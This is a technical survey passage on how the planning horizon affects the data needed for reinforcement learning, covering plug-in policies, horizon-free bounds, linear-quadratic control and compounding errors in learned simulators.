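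Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, state the resulting conjecture that at least SA·H/η² episodes are needed. They add that many earlier guarantees had secondary terms that grew with H, so those guarantees were meaningful only when there were more episodes than periods per episode. In control problems with very long episodes, the interesting case is when there are fewer episodes than periods per episode.

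In 2020, Ruosong Wang and co-authors refuted the conjecture with an algorithm called trajectory synthesis, which needs about S⁵A⁴/η³ episodes times a power of log H. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) explain the logarithm in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm uses a finite grid of candidate models and evaluates the optimal policy of each, reusing data from one policy to evaluate the others. Longer horizons need a finer grid, so the number of policies grows as a power of H, but the number of episodes depends on that number only through its logarithm. The algorithm takes exponential time, so it is only of theoretical interest.

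Zhang and colleagues then found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and needs far less data. They measure it by regret, the sum of the policy losses over all K episodes while the algorithm is still learning. Up to logarithms, including log H, the regret is at most

√(SAK) + S²A

The first term cannot be improved, because it is already the minimum for contextual bandits, the one-period version of the problem. In a contextual bandit, the decision-maker sees a state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the action does not affect what comes next. Going by the leading term alone, planning a million periods ahead therefore requires only logarithmic factors more data than planning one period ahead.

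### Removing the logarithm

Li, Wang and Yang removed H from the episode count. Their algorithm needs (SA)^O(S)/η⁵ episodes, where O(S) is some constant multiple of the number of states. With a sampling simulator, about S⁶A⁴/η³ batches of H samples each are enough. They count in batches of H because, in the worst case, every method needs at least about H samples to find a good policy, however loosely one defines "good".

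Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, combined independence from H with the best possible leading term. Their regret is at most

√(SAK) + S⁸A³

up to logarithms of S, A, K and the permitted probability of failure, none of which involve H.

One of their main ideas is that the H lists of optimal values are related. For each state and action, the average of the next state's value under the estimated probabilities has to be accurate for every list, and checking H unrelated lists adds a factor of log H. But if rewards are never negative, having more time left can never lower a state's optimal value, so every value stays the same or falls as the end approaches.

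If we round each value down to a multiple of 0.01, the rounded value of a state can fall at most 100 times, because values lie between 0 and 1. With ten states, there can be at most 1,000 falls in total, so there are at most 1,001 different rounded lists. These limits hold whether the episode has ten thousand periods or a billion.

Simple rounding doesn't quite work because it can create noise. If half of the next states are worth slightly more than 0.01 and half slightly less, their true values are almost equal, but their rounded values are 0.01 and 0. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only the values that are far from the average and treat the rest separately.

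To control the rest, they prove a bound on the total surprise in an episode, where the surprise at each step is the difference between the next state's optimal value and its average beforehand. The expected absolute surprises add up to at most 2S, or 20 for ten states, however long the episode is. A limit on the variance of the total would not guarantee this, because a million independent surprises of size 0.001 have a total variance of 1 but absolute sizes that add up to 1,000. The optimal values cannot keep fluctuating this way when the same few states and the same probabilities recur throughout an episode.

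The price of removing log H is high, as the requirements for ten states, two actions and a loss of 10 percent show:

| Result | Episodes needed | Example | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory synthesis | S⁵A⁴/η³ | 1.6 billion | Logarithmic |
| Zhang and colleagues | SA/η² + S²A/η | 4,000 | Logarithmic |
| Li, Wang and Yang | (SA)^O(S)/η⁵ | 10¹⁸, if O(S) is exactly S | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/η² + S⁸A³/η | 8 billion | None |

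The example again leaves out constants and logarithms, but the logarithm of a million is only about 14. For any realistic horizon, a bound with a few factors of log H is much more useful than one with S⁸A³. In the regret bound of Zhou and colleagues, the optimal leading term exceeds the second term only after about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes. They regard the second term as the main open problem. If nobody can remove it, long-horizon planning may still have a real difference from bandits when data are limited, but that difference would depend on the number of states, not on the horizon.

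### Whether these are plug-in policies

None of the four algorithms in the table is a plain plug-in policy. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, for example, add a bonus to the estimated value of each state-action pair. The bonus is larger for pairs that have been tried less often, which steers the algorithm toward them. One could object that this bonus prevents the errors from compounding, and that a plain plug-in policy would lack that protection.

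Ren and colleagues answer this objection. They apply the plain plug-in recipe to a fixed log of K episodes, with no bonus or other correction. Let d be the share of the data that belongs to the least common state-action pair. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1 and the probabilities are the same in every period, the policy loss is, up to logarithms, at most

√(1/(K·d)) + S/(K·d)

H appears only inside the logarithms. When every state-action pair is equally common, d is 1/(SA), and the first term gives the familiar SA/η² episodes. The bonus therefore serves to collect data. Once the data include every pair often enough, the plug-in policy is nearly horizon-free without it.

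The proof avoids adding up a separate error for each period. Like the proof of the cubic rate, it has to bound the sum of the one-step variances over an episode. Ren and colleagues bound this sum using the error in the average of the squared values, bound that error using the fourth powers, and so on. Each step puts the remaining unknown term under another square root. After five steps, a crude bound of H enters the result only as H^(1/32), about 1.5 for a million periods.

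Coverage matters much more than the horizon in this formula. If the least common pair makes up one in 1,000 transitions instead of one in 20, reducing the first term to a 10 percent loss takes 100,000 episodes instead of 2,000. The second term is also seriously restrictive when there are many states. With 10,000 states, K·d must be about 100,000 to reduce that term to 10 percent, compared with 100 for the first term. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor of S comes from their proof technique, since the plug-in policy depends on the same data as the model.

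Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, extend the idea beyond counting. They start with a set of candidate models, which must include the true one, and find the model that makes the data most likely. They describe maximum likelihood followed by planning as perhaps the simplest version of model-based learning. However, they don't plan in the most likely model alone. They keep all the models that fit the data almost as well, and what happens next depends on the setting:

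- When the learner collects data along the way, the algorithm is optimistic. It chooses the policy and the model that together promise the highest value. The bound on regret contains log H.
- When the data are a fixed log, the algorithm is pessimistic. It chooses the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of the remaining models. If there are finitely many candidate models, the bound on policy loss does not contain H at all.

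So neither result is about the plug-in policy in the strict sense. Because the second algorithm is pessimistic, it only needs data that cover one good policy, while Ren and colleagues need data that cover every state-action pair.

These bounds are also smaller when the total reward varies less. If the transitions and the good policy are deterministic and rewards do not vary, the loss in the fixed-log setting falls in proportion to 1/K instead of 1/√K, so ten times as much data cuts it to a tenth instead of about a third.

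The variance also matters when the best attainable value is far below the largest possible one. Suppose the best policy earns only 5 percent of the maximum. A relative loss of 10 percent is then 0.5 percent of the maximum. Under the formula SA/η², limiting the loss to this level takes 400 times as many episodes as limiting it to 10 percent of the maximum. But a total between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.05 has a variance of at most 0.05, which reduces the factor to about 20 in the bound of Wang, Zhou and colleagues.

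### The same problem with a higher discount factor

The worst-case problem changes with the horizon, because the rare exit becomes rarer as γ rises. If the problem stays fixed and only γ rises, the planner may face an easier task. Shapiro and Cheng (2021), in *Central Limit Theorem and Sample Complexity of Stationary Stochastic Programs*, study the plug-in method under the name sample average approximation, in which N observations of a random disturbance replace its true distribution. They conclude that the sample size needed for a given relative error is not sensitive to the discount factor, even when it is very close to 1, and their numerical experiments agree with the theory.

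*Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) explains that the error grows roughly in proportion to the optimal value. The error grows this way for the shop that restocks every day. Here N counts single observations, so the dependence on the horizon disappears even without grouping the data into episodes.

Shapiro and Cheng's limit theorem is for the estimated optimal value, so it describes value error. Zurek and Chen's bound leads to a similar conclusion for policy loss. As a share of the largest possible value, the bound depends on the horizon only if the spans, the gaps between the highest and lowest state values, grow with the horizon. The spans hardly grow for the two-condition machine, so the roughly 270 samples per pair that were enough for a loss of 10 percent at a horizon of 100 are also enough at 1,000.

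This is a clear case against the folklore, but it depends on the structure of the problem. In the machine and shop problems, a bad period has a limited effect on later ones. For an option that can end for good, the difference between the best and worst states grows with the horizon, and so does the number of transitions needed.

### When the horizon matters again

All the horizon-free results assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. An episode of 100 periods then provides 100 observations of one set of probabilities. If the probabilities can differ in every period, there are H sets to learn, and each episode provides only one observation of each. Ren and colleagues say this multiplies the number of episodes needed by H. Zhang and colleagues point out that the corresponding factor of √H in the regret is unavoidable.

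*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the best possible rate for episodic problems as SA·H³/ε² episodes when the loss is in reward units. This matches the H⁴ that Li, Wei and colleagues found for such problems, because they counted transitions and each episode has H of them. When the loss is expressed as a share, the rate is SA·H/η² episodes, which Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured for the case of constant probabilities. For a loss of 10 percent on the ten-condition machine, the 2,000 episodes become 20,000 at a horizon of 10, 200,000 at 100 and 2 million at 1,000.

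*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the cube of the horizon to the growing variance of returns, the accumulation of that variance over the periods, and a union bound, used to ensure that the estimates for all periods are accurate at once. But a union bound normally adds only a logarithmic factor. Units account for two of the three factors of the horizon, and the need to learn each period separately better explains the third, because that factor disappears when the periods share their probabilities.

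The formula assumes that data from one period give no information about the next. If wear rises slowly as a machine ages, an owner can combine records from neighbouring months, and the requirement lies between the two cases.

The dependence on the horizon also reappears when the loss matters in absolute terms. Suppose an expert would tell the owner the true wear probabilities for a fee of 5 reward units. The owner should then compare the plug-in policy's loss with 5, whatever the horizon. Guaranteeing a loss below the fee takes about 800 transitions at a horizon of 10, 800,000 at 100 and 800 million at 1,000.

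An absolute standard does not always favour the expert, though, because the owner can buy more data when more is at stake. Suppose each simulated transition costs 0.00001 reward units and the loss equals the formula's bound. The total of cost and loss is then smallest at about 370,000 transitions for a horizon of 100 and 3.7 million for a horizon of 1,000. That total is about 11 reward units in the first case and 110 in the second, which is 11 percent of the largest possible value in both.

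## Whether the system recovers from a mistaken action

A longer horizon makes planning harder when a valuable option can end permanently, because a mistake that ends the option cannot be undone. It makes planning hardly any harder for the two-condition machine, because the owner can repair a worn machine in the next period.

Suppose a planner takes one wrong action and acts optimally from then on. With rewards between 0 and 1, the immediate loss is at most 1. The rest of the loss comes from starting the next period in a worse state. This part is at most the span, which is the gap between the highest and lowest state values. The span stays at about 0.91 for the machine, but it may be as large as the horizon for an option that can end.

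### Three measures of recovery

One way to separate recovery from discounting is to drop the discount factor and judge a policy by its average reward per period over an unlimited future. The effective horizon is then infinite, so if the loss per period always grew with the horizon, no finite amount of data would be enough.

Zurek and Chen measure the difficulty of such problems with three quantities:

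- The diameter D is the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, for a planner who takes the fastest route.
- The mixing time τ is the time a policy takes to forget its starting point. After τ periods, the probabilities of the states are within an L1 distance of 1/2 of their long-run values, wherever the process began. The uniform mixing time is the mixing time of the slowest policy.
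- The span, in this setting, is the total extra reward that an optimal planner collects over an unlimited future by starting in the best state instead of the worst.

The span is at most D, because a planner in the worst state can reach the best one in D periods on average and loses at most 1 in reward per period on the way. The span is also at most three times the uniform mixing time.

The machine has a diameter of 10, because a good machine runs for ten periods on average before it wears out, and a repair takes only one. Its uniform mixing time is infinite, because this measure covers every policy, including bad ones. For example, if the owner always repairs a good machine and never repairs a worn one, the machine stays in its starting condition forever. A problem can therefore be easy even if some policies never recover, as long as good ones do.

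### Planning for an unlimited future

Zurek and Chen prove that a slightly modified plug-in policy comes within ε of the best average reward with about

SA·D/ε² samples, or SA·τ/ε² samples

in total, leaving out constants and logarithms. The planner doesn't have to know D or τ, and no method can improve on either rate in the worst case. The first formula is the same as the one for discounted problems with the loss stated as a share of the largest possible value, except that the diameter has replaced the effective horizon. For the machine and ε = 0.1, it gives 1,000 samples for each state-action pair, even though the plan never ends.

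The main modification is anchoring. Before solving the estimated model, the planner picks any one state and changes the model so that every action leads there with probability 1/n, where n is the number of samples per state-action pair. With the remaining probability, the next state follows the estimates.

If a small sample misses every transition between two parts of a problem, the estimated model contains no path between them. Anchoring reconnects them. It also makes the estimated problem almost equivalent to a discounted one with an effective horizon of n periods, so the planning horizon lengthens as the data grow. The distortion it introduces is of order 1/n, which is small next to a sampling error of order 1/√n.

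The diameter result needs only anchoring. For the mixing-time result, Zurek and Chen also add a tiny random amount to each reward, and using both changes together achieves both rates. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) points out that the diameter guarantee applies to the anchored model, not to the estimated model itself. The paper achieves the same rate without the extra logarithms or a minimum sample size.

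### A state that seems permanent

The span can be far smaller than the diameter, so a rate that used only the true span would be better still. Zurek and Chen construct a problem with two states to show that the plug-in policy cannot achieve it. The version for n = 100 samples per pair works as follows:

- In state 1, the planner earns 0.51 per period, with a 1 percent chance each period of dropping to state 2.
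- In state 2, the planner can stay and earn 0.50 per period forever. The alternative is to try to return to state 1, which earns nothing and succeeds with a chance of 1 percent per period.

The best policy is to stay in state 2 once there. Starting in state 1 is worth an extra 0.01 per period for an average of 100 periods, which is only 1 more in total than starting in state 2, so the true span is 1.

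There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 samples from state 1 shows a drop. State 1 then appears to give a reward of 0.51 per period forever. If the data also contain at least one successful return, the plug-in planner will leave state 2, because over an unlimited future a gain of 0.01 per period outweighs any finite loss of reward on the way to state 1. The planner actually spends an average of 100 periods in state 1, drops back, and then spends another 100 periods with no reward. Its average reward is 0.255 per period instead of 0.50.

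Zurek and Chen prove that such a failure has a probability of at least 4 percent, which is enough for their theorem, though the actual probability is about 23 percent. They build a version of the problem for every n, with chances of 1/n in place of 1 percent, and the loss stays near a quarter of a reward unit per period in all of them. A bound based only on the true span would give a loss of about √(1/n), which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. In the estimated model, however, the span is about n/2. The real bound contains both spans, and this example shows that the estimated one is necessary.

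The problem in this example changes along with n, so the example does not show that the plug-in policy keeps failing as data accumulate. In the version with 1 percent chances, 1,000 samples per pair reduce the probability of seeing no drop to 1 in 23,000. That version has a diameter of 100, so the diameter formula already implies that 100 samples per pair are far too few. Anchoring would also prevent this mistake. With a single return in the data, leaving state 2 looks worthwhile only if the effective horizon is longer than about 5,000 periods, and the anchored planner uses an effective horizon of 100.

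*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) cites the example as proof that the average-reward plug-in approach cannot achieve the best rate in terms of the true span. According to *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, other methods can achieve that rate up to logarithmic factors, even without knowing the span in advance. This is one of the few places in the theory where a plug-in policy is provably worse than the best alternative, and it happens because the horizon is unlimited and the system recovers slowly from a mistaken action.

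### Feedback in an unstable system

In engineering, a system often recovers only because the policy keeps measuring the state and correcting any deviation. The standard test case is the linear-quadratic regulator, in which the state and the action are lists of numbers. The next state is A times the state plus B times the action plus random noise, where A and B are tables of numbers that the planner estimates from data. The cost is a weighted sum of squares of the states and actions.

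The simplest case has one number of each kind:

x′ = 1.2x + u + noise

Here x could be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and u the steering correction. Without correction, a deviation grows by 20 percent every period. The cost per period is x² + u², and the noise has variance 1. The planner aims to minimize the average cost over an infinite horizon.

Suppose the planner's model has a growth factor a, which may differ from 1.2. Under the Bellman equation, a deviation of x adds P·x² to the total cost in the model, where

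P² = a²·P + 1

and the best action is u = −k·x, with k = aP/(1 + P). In reality, this controller multiplies a deviation by 1.2 − k each period. If that factor lies between −1 and 1, the real average cost is

(1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²)

With the correct model, k is 0.79 and the average cost is 1.95. The table shows what happens with other models.

| Growth factor in the model | Forecast of an uncontrolled deviation after 20 periods | k | Real factor per period under control | Extra cost compared with the optimum |
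|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 22 times too high | 0.99 | 0.21 | 5.9% |
| 1.3 | 5 times too high | 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.5% |
| 1.2 | correct | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 38 times too low | 0.62 | 0.58 | 7.0% |
| 0.6 | 1 million times too low | 0.33 | 0.87 | 139% |
| 0.35 | 50 billion times too low | 0.18 | 1.02 | unlimited |

The model with a factor of 1.3 forecasts the uncontrolled system poorly because its error compounds twenty times, but its controller performs only 1.5 percent worse than the best one. The controller acts on the real deviation, which it measures in every period, so past forecast errors do not affect the current decision. The model's forecasts also stay close to the real path when the system is under control. Three periods after a disturbance of size 1, the model predicts a deviation of 0.07 and the real one is 0.03, with both shrinking toward zero.

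This protection is limited, because the controller keeps the system stable only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2, which requires a growth factor in the model between about 0.39 and 2.53. With a growth factor of 0.35, the corrections are slightly too weak, and deviations grow by 2 percent per period. The typical deviation is then about 5 after 20 periods, 35 after 100 and 84,000 after 500, compared with 1.1 under the best controller. The horizon hardly matters within these limits, but beyond them the cost grows exponentially with the horizon, as the folklore about compounding errors suggests.

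### The square of the model error

In the table, doubling the model error from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the extra cost about four times as large. Hardt and Recht explain that the average cost is a smooth function of k with zero slope at the best k, so a small error in k raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error. Since k changes smoothly with the model, the extra cost is also proportional to the square of the model error. The same flatness near the optimum reduces the extra cost for the shop that restocks every day.

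In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) gave a rigorous proof for systems with many states. They observe that worry about compounding errors had led most researchers to build explicit protection against model error into their controllers. They prove that the plug-in controller's loss is at most a constant times ε², where ε is the largest error in A or B, provided ε is small enough. Sampling error usually falls as 1/√N with N observations, so the loss falls as 1/N.

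In the scalar case, suppose the planner knows the effect of u and estimates only the growth factor, from 100 periods recorded under a controller close to the best one. The typical error is then about 0.09, and the average loss is about 1.3 percent. With 10,000 periods, the average loss falls to about 0.013 percent. Even with only 100 periods, the error would have to be about nine times its typical size to destabilise the system.

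Mania and colleagues compare the plug-in controller with one that Dean and co-authors designed to withstand model errors. The robust controller's loss guarantee is proportional to ε instead of ε², so the plug-in controller has the better guarantee when estimates are precise. However, the robust controller's guarantee holds for much larger errors. In experiments by Dean and co-authors, the plug-in controller likewise needed more accurate estimates to work at all, but did better once it had them.

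How small the error must be is explicit in the work of Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*. If the errors in A and B are both below

1/(54·P⁵)

then the loss is at most 142·P⁸ times the squared error, where P now stands for the size of the table that plays the role of P in the scalar equation. The result applies to any system that some linear controller can stabilise, if the costs and the noise are suitably scaled.

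This is extremely conservative as a practical test. For the scalar system, P is 1.95, and the guarantee covers only errors below 0.00065, while the real controller tolerates errors more than a thousand times as large. Within the guaranteed range, the bound on the loss is about 10,000 times the real loss. The theorem shows that there is a threshold and that the loss is quadratic below it, but it gives little information about where the threshold is for a particular system.

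Simchowitz and Foster also consider a planner who has to learn while controlling. Following the plug-in controller exactly is then a mistake, because the action is always the same multiple of the state, so the data cannot separate their effects. With k = 0.79, the systems x′ = 1.2x + u and x′ = 1.6x + 1.5u behave almost identically. Simchowitz and Foster therefore add random noise to the actions and reduce it over time. The noise adds to the loss but improves the estimates. With the best balance, the total loss over T periods grows as √T, so the average loss per period tends to zero. They prove that no method can make the total loss grow more slowly.

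### Systems that tolerate almost no error

The threshold can be so close to zero that the quadratic guarantee is useless. Hardt and Recht describe a register that holds two numbers. In each period, the second number replaces the first, and the planner's action becomes the new second number. The only cost is the squared difference between the two numbers, so the best action is to repeat the second number.

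If the action is even slightly stronger than in the model, the system is unstable. With an excess of 1 percent, the number grows by 1 percent per period and is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 periods. Without a controller, the register is stable because any number in it is gone within two periods, so the instability comes entirely from a policy that is optimal in the model.

This example lies outside the theorems because its objective doesn't penalize actions, or large numbers as long as they are equal. Mania and colleagues assume that the objective penalizes every deviation and every action, as do Simchowitz and Foster. Hardt and Recht show that penalizing actions makes the register's controller more stable but worse at keeping the two numbers equal.

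They find a subtler problem when the planner observes the state only through a noisy sensor. In their example, a better sensor makes the system more fragile, because the optimal controller then relies more heavily on the model. Mania and colleagues prove the quadratic rate for systems with noisy sensors too, but again only for small enough model errors.

Systems with many states and few controls can have tiny thresholds even when every deviation is penalized. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) shows that such systems can be statistically hard to estimate. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to control. Its example is a chain of states in which the planner can act only on the last one. Each state passes a fraction μ of its value to the one before it, back to the first state, which never settles without control.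 The planner doesn't know whether the link into the first state pushes it up or down, and a controller that assumes the wrong sign makes every deviation worse.

With ten states and μ = 1/2, an action has shrunk to 1/512 of its original size when it reaches the final link, so its effect is hard to see behind the noise. For actions with an average square of 1 and a failure probability of 5 percent, the lower bound of Tsiamis and colleagues gives these minimum numbers of observations:

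| States in the chain | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 260 billion |

A chain can also be too sensitive. If each state sums all past values of the one before it, small disturbances build up along the chain. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the loss from learning during control still grows as √T, but the factor in front of √T can grow exponentially with the number of states. For systems built around such a chain, their lower bound on the factor is about 40 with 21 states and 29,000 with 41.

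These lower bounds apply to every method, so they give no reason to replace the plug-in controller. They do show that the constants in the quadratic guarantees can hide most of the difficulty. The bounds grow exponentially with the number of states between the controls and the part of the system that needs controlling, not with the planning horizon.

*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that these failures can occur even in systems that are easy to estimate, unlike the chain above, where the observations contain almost no information about the sign of the final link. Its example is a similar chain with noise in every state and an unstable first state, which the actions may also affect slightly and directly. If the first state doubles every period and each link passes on a quarter of its signal, any controller that stabilises the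 system without the direct effect fails when that effect exceeds 0.001 with ten states, or one millionth with twenty. Two nearly identical systems can therefore have no stabilising controller in common.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the plug-in controller on a chain of this kind in which only the direct effect was unknown. Estimating this single number by least squares is easy, and the accuracy does not depend on the length of the chain. But the number of observations needed to stabilise the system in 90 percent of 200 runs grew exponentially with the number of states, because the estimation error that the controller could tolerate shrank exponentially.

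Tsiamis and colleagues also identify when learning is easy, using the controllability index, which is the number of periods the planner's actions need to reach every part of the system. If no link in the chain is too weak and this index grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the amount of data needed grows only as a power of the number of states. The scalar system has an index of 1, since every action affects the whole state in the next period.

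## Whether the error is sampling noise or a wrong model

With enough data, counting transitions between a few known states gives an estimate that converges to the truth, and so does fitting a linear model to a linear system. The favourable results for plug-in policies rely on this convergence. They assume that the true model is among the candidates and that the data include every action that matters.

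People who plan with learned simulators, usually large neural networks, can rarely count on either, and they still report that errors compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists this among the field's open problems. According to the paper, small errors feed into later predictions until the simulated path could no longer occur in reality. A planner who optimises against such a simulator may also choose plans that look valuable only because the model is wrong.

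### A model that more data will not correct

Suppose an option pays 1 per period until it ends. Half of these options never end, and the other half have a 10 percent chance of ending each period. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart in advance. A planner must choose once between a new option and a safe income of 0.3 per period. At γ = 0.99, the option is worth 54.6 on average and the safe income is worth 30.

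The planner's model assumes the same chance of ending for every option in every period. The data cover the first ten periods of past options. Dividing the number of endings by the number of periods observed gives a chance of about 3.9 percent, which makes an option worth only 20, so the plug-in planner takes the safe income and loses 45 percent of the attainable value. At γ = 0.9 the same model causes no loss, because under the model the option is worth 7.4 instead of 7.6, and the safe income is worth only 3.

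More records of this kind make the right choice less likely. With ten records, the estimate is low enough for the right choice about 29 percent of the time, by chance, but with a thousand it almost never is. The cause is misspecification, the model error that remains even with unlimited data because no candidate model is right. Misspecification can easily produce the one-sided errors that the worst-case examples require.

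### Actions missing from the log

Poor coverage can do similar damage. Suppose the previous owner of the two-condition machine always ran it at the same speed and repaired it whenever it was worn. We can then estimate this policy's value, 91.0, fairly precisely from the log. The machine also has twenty other speeds, each with a true value of only 80 because it wears the machine faster.

Counting gives no estimate for these settings, since there are no tries to divide by. A neural network estimates every setting, tried or not. Suppose its estimates for the untried settings are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. With one untried setting, there is a 14 percent chance that its estimate exceeds 91. With twenty, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent, and the highest estimate averages about 99. The planner therefore almost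 always picks an untried setting and earns 80. Another decade of the same log would not change this. Here the optimizer's curse lowers what the planner earns, in addition to making the result fall short of the estimate.

Builders of learned simulators describe the same mechanism. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates on action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are, though not every optimised plan leaves the range of the data. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on automated driving, refits its model on the states that the planner actually reaches. It also adds staged failures annotated by an expert, since a car cannot safely explore failures on the road.

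*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for planners that generate a video of each candidate action's outcome and pick the action whose outcome looks best. The loss is at most the model's typical error on the logged data times a factor for how poorly the data cover the best and chosen actions, plus a term for any value the planner gives up by not picking the model's best action. If the data contain the best action half of the time and the chosen action one time in a hundred, the factor is about 10. It rises to about 100 if the chosen action appears one time in 10,000, and it is unbounded if that action never appears. These planners make a single decision per video, so poor coverage can be a problem even without a long series of decisions.

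Kim and colleagues also used the bound to build a practical test. They estimated the model's error and the coverage from data, then used these estimates to sort decisions into trusted and untrusted ones. In a simulated task of pushing objects across a table, the trusted decisions had an average loss of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The realism of the videos did not indicate which decisions were good.

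### Jiang's diagnosis

Nan Jiang, who posed the 2018 open problem about long horizons with Agarwal, came back to the subject six years later. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, asks why learned models have such a bad reputation for compounding when the theory gives them no worse a dependence on the horizon than other methods. The answer starts from an exact equation for the value error of a fixed policy:

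value error = γ/(1 − γ) · average of Σ [P̂(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)]·V̂(s′)

This is the earlier error identity with the two models' roles exchanged. The average is now over the states and actions that the policy visits in reality, and the values V̂ come from the estimated model. Errors in places the policy never goes do not count. Replacing V̂ with the largest possible value, V_max, gives

value error ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · average L1 distance

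If V_max stays fixed, the bound grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. For example, with a V_max of 100 and an average L1 distance of 0.001, it is 1 at a horizon of 10 and 10 at a horizon of 100. The simulation lemma's bound becomes quadratic when V_max also grows with the horizon. Jiang points out that almost every method that learns from single transitions has at least linear growth, and that popular model-free methods often have quadratic growth when used for planning.

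The planner chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most likely. In theory, if the true model is a candidate, this makes the L1 distance small on average over the log, given enough data. Coverage then bounds the policy's error. If the policy visits no state-action pair more than twenty times as often as the log does, its average error is at most twenty times the average error over the log.

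Practitioners rarely fit their models this way. They typically train a deterministic network, which outputs a single next state, to minimise the squared distance between that state and the one observed. A small squared error does not imply a small L1 distance, which is the error the theorem uses. If the real transitions are also deterministic, the L1 distance is 0 when the prediction is exactly right and 2, its maximum, when the prediction is off by any amount, even a thousandth.

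If the next state is uncertain, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible states, which may be impossible. If a cyclist is equally likely to pass a post on the left or the right, the average path runs straight into the post, and a model fitted to minimize squared error would predict that path even with unlimited data.

On this diagnosis, the horizon multiplies the one-step error just as the theory says, but the error was never small in the required sense. Squared error is still adequate if the value function is smooth. Suppose that moving the state by a distance d changes its value in the learned model by at most c·d. If the real process is deterministic as well, then

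value error ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · c · average prediction distance

With c = 2, γ = 0.99 and predictions that are off by 0.01 on average, the value error is at most about 2. A slightly wrong prediction is harmless under this condition, but not in a game where a ball one pixel lower counts as lost.

Linear control is the standard case where squared error works. With normally distributed noise, least squares is the same as maximum likelihood, and the value is a quadratic function of the state, so it changes gradually. This helps explain why the plug-in controller performs well even though neural simulators with a similar loss may not. Jiang's explanation is a plausible reading of the evidence, but it does not establish how often the proposed cause is responsible.

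### How fast forecasts drift

Smoothness of the transitions matters as well. Suppose that two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one period later if the planner takes the same action in both. L is called a Lipschitz constant. Let e be the largest one-step prediction error and D(H) the gap between forecast and reality after H steps. In each step, the model adds a new error of at most e, and the existing gap grows by a factor of at most L, so

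D(H) ≤ L·D(H − 1) + e

The gap starts at zero. It is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. Adding up the series gives

D(H) ≤ e·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or e·H when L is exactly 1. After 50 steps the results are very different:

| L | Largest gap after 50 steps | Growth with more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 e | Levels off at 10 e |
| 1 | 50 e | Proportional to H |
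| 1.1 | 1,164 e | About 10 percent per step |

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for random transitions too. They measure the gap by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a prediction close to the true next state counts as a small error. L can be the constant of the model or of the real process, whichever is smaller. The bound holds with equality in deterministic linear systems.

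L also depends on the policy. In the lane-keeping example, L is 1.2 without steering, and the 50-step bound is about 45,500e. Under the best controller, L is 0.41 and the bound is 1.7e.

Asadi and colleagues derive a bound on value error proportional to γe/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)), valid when γL is below 1. Raising the effective horizon from 100 to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 11 when L is 0.9 and by about 100 when L is 1. Whether the bound grows with the square of the horizon, as in the folklore, therefore depends on whether old errors fade, which they do when L is below 1.

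A learned model can predict well from real states but poorly from its own predictions. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates this with a game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets with moving bullseyes. The model predicts each pixel from the current image, which does not show which way a bullseye is moving. It can predict everything else perfectly, but a wrong guess about the bullseye produces an image that could never occur in the game. The model has not been trained on such images, so it makes further errors, and within a few steps whole targets vanish from its predictions.

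Another model of the same type makes the same errors on real images but recovers from them and remains useful for planning, so one-step accuracy on real data cannot distinguish the two models. Jiang cites the impossible images as evidence that the L1 distance was large all along, since a model with a small L1 distance would mostly produce real images.

Recent experiments show that errors grow less uniformly than the folklore suggests. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of network on the same randomly collected episodes from simple physical scenes and games. Each network saw ten real steps and then forecast 90 more without correction. On the three tasks used to compare error growth, the error of one network, MoSim, grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed much less with the horizon.

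Fast error growth did not always mean a bad forecast, though. For a rotating body, MoSim's squared error over the 90 steps was about 0.0000001, against 0.0012 for the next best network and 0.084 for the worst. On the video game Pong, MoSim had the largest error of the four. Li and colleagues suggest that the other networks' forecasts gradually stop depending on the starting point and reflect only how the system generally behaves. Such forecasts have little room to get worse. The study tested no policies, so it does not measure policy loss.

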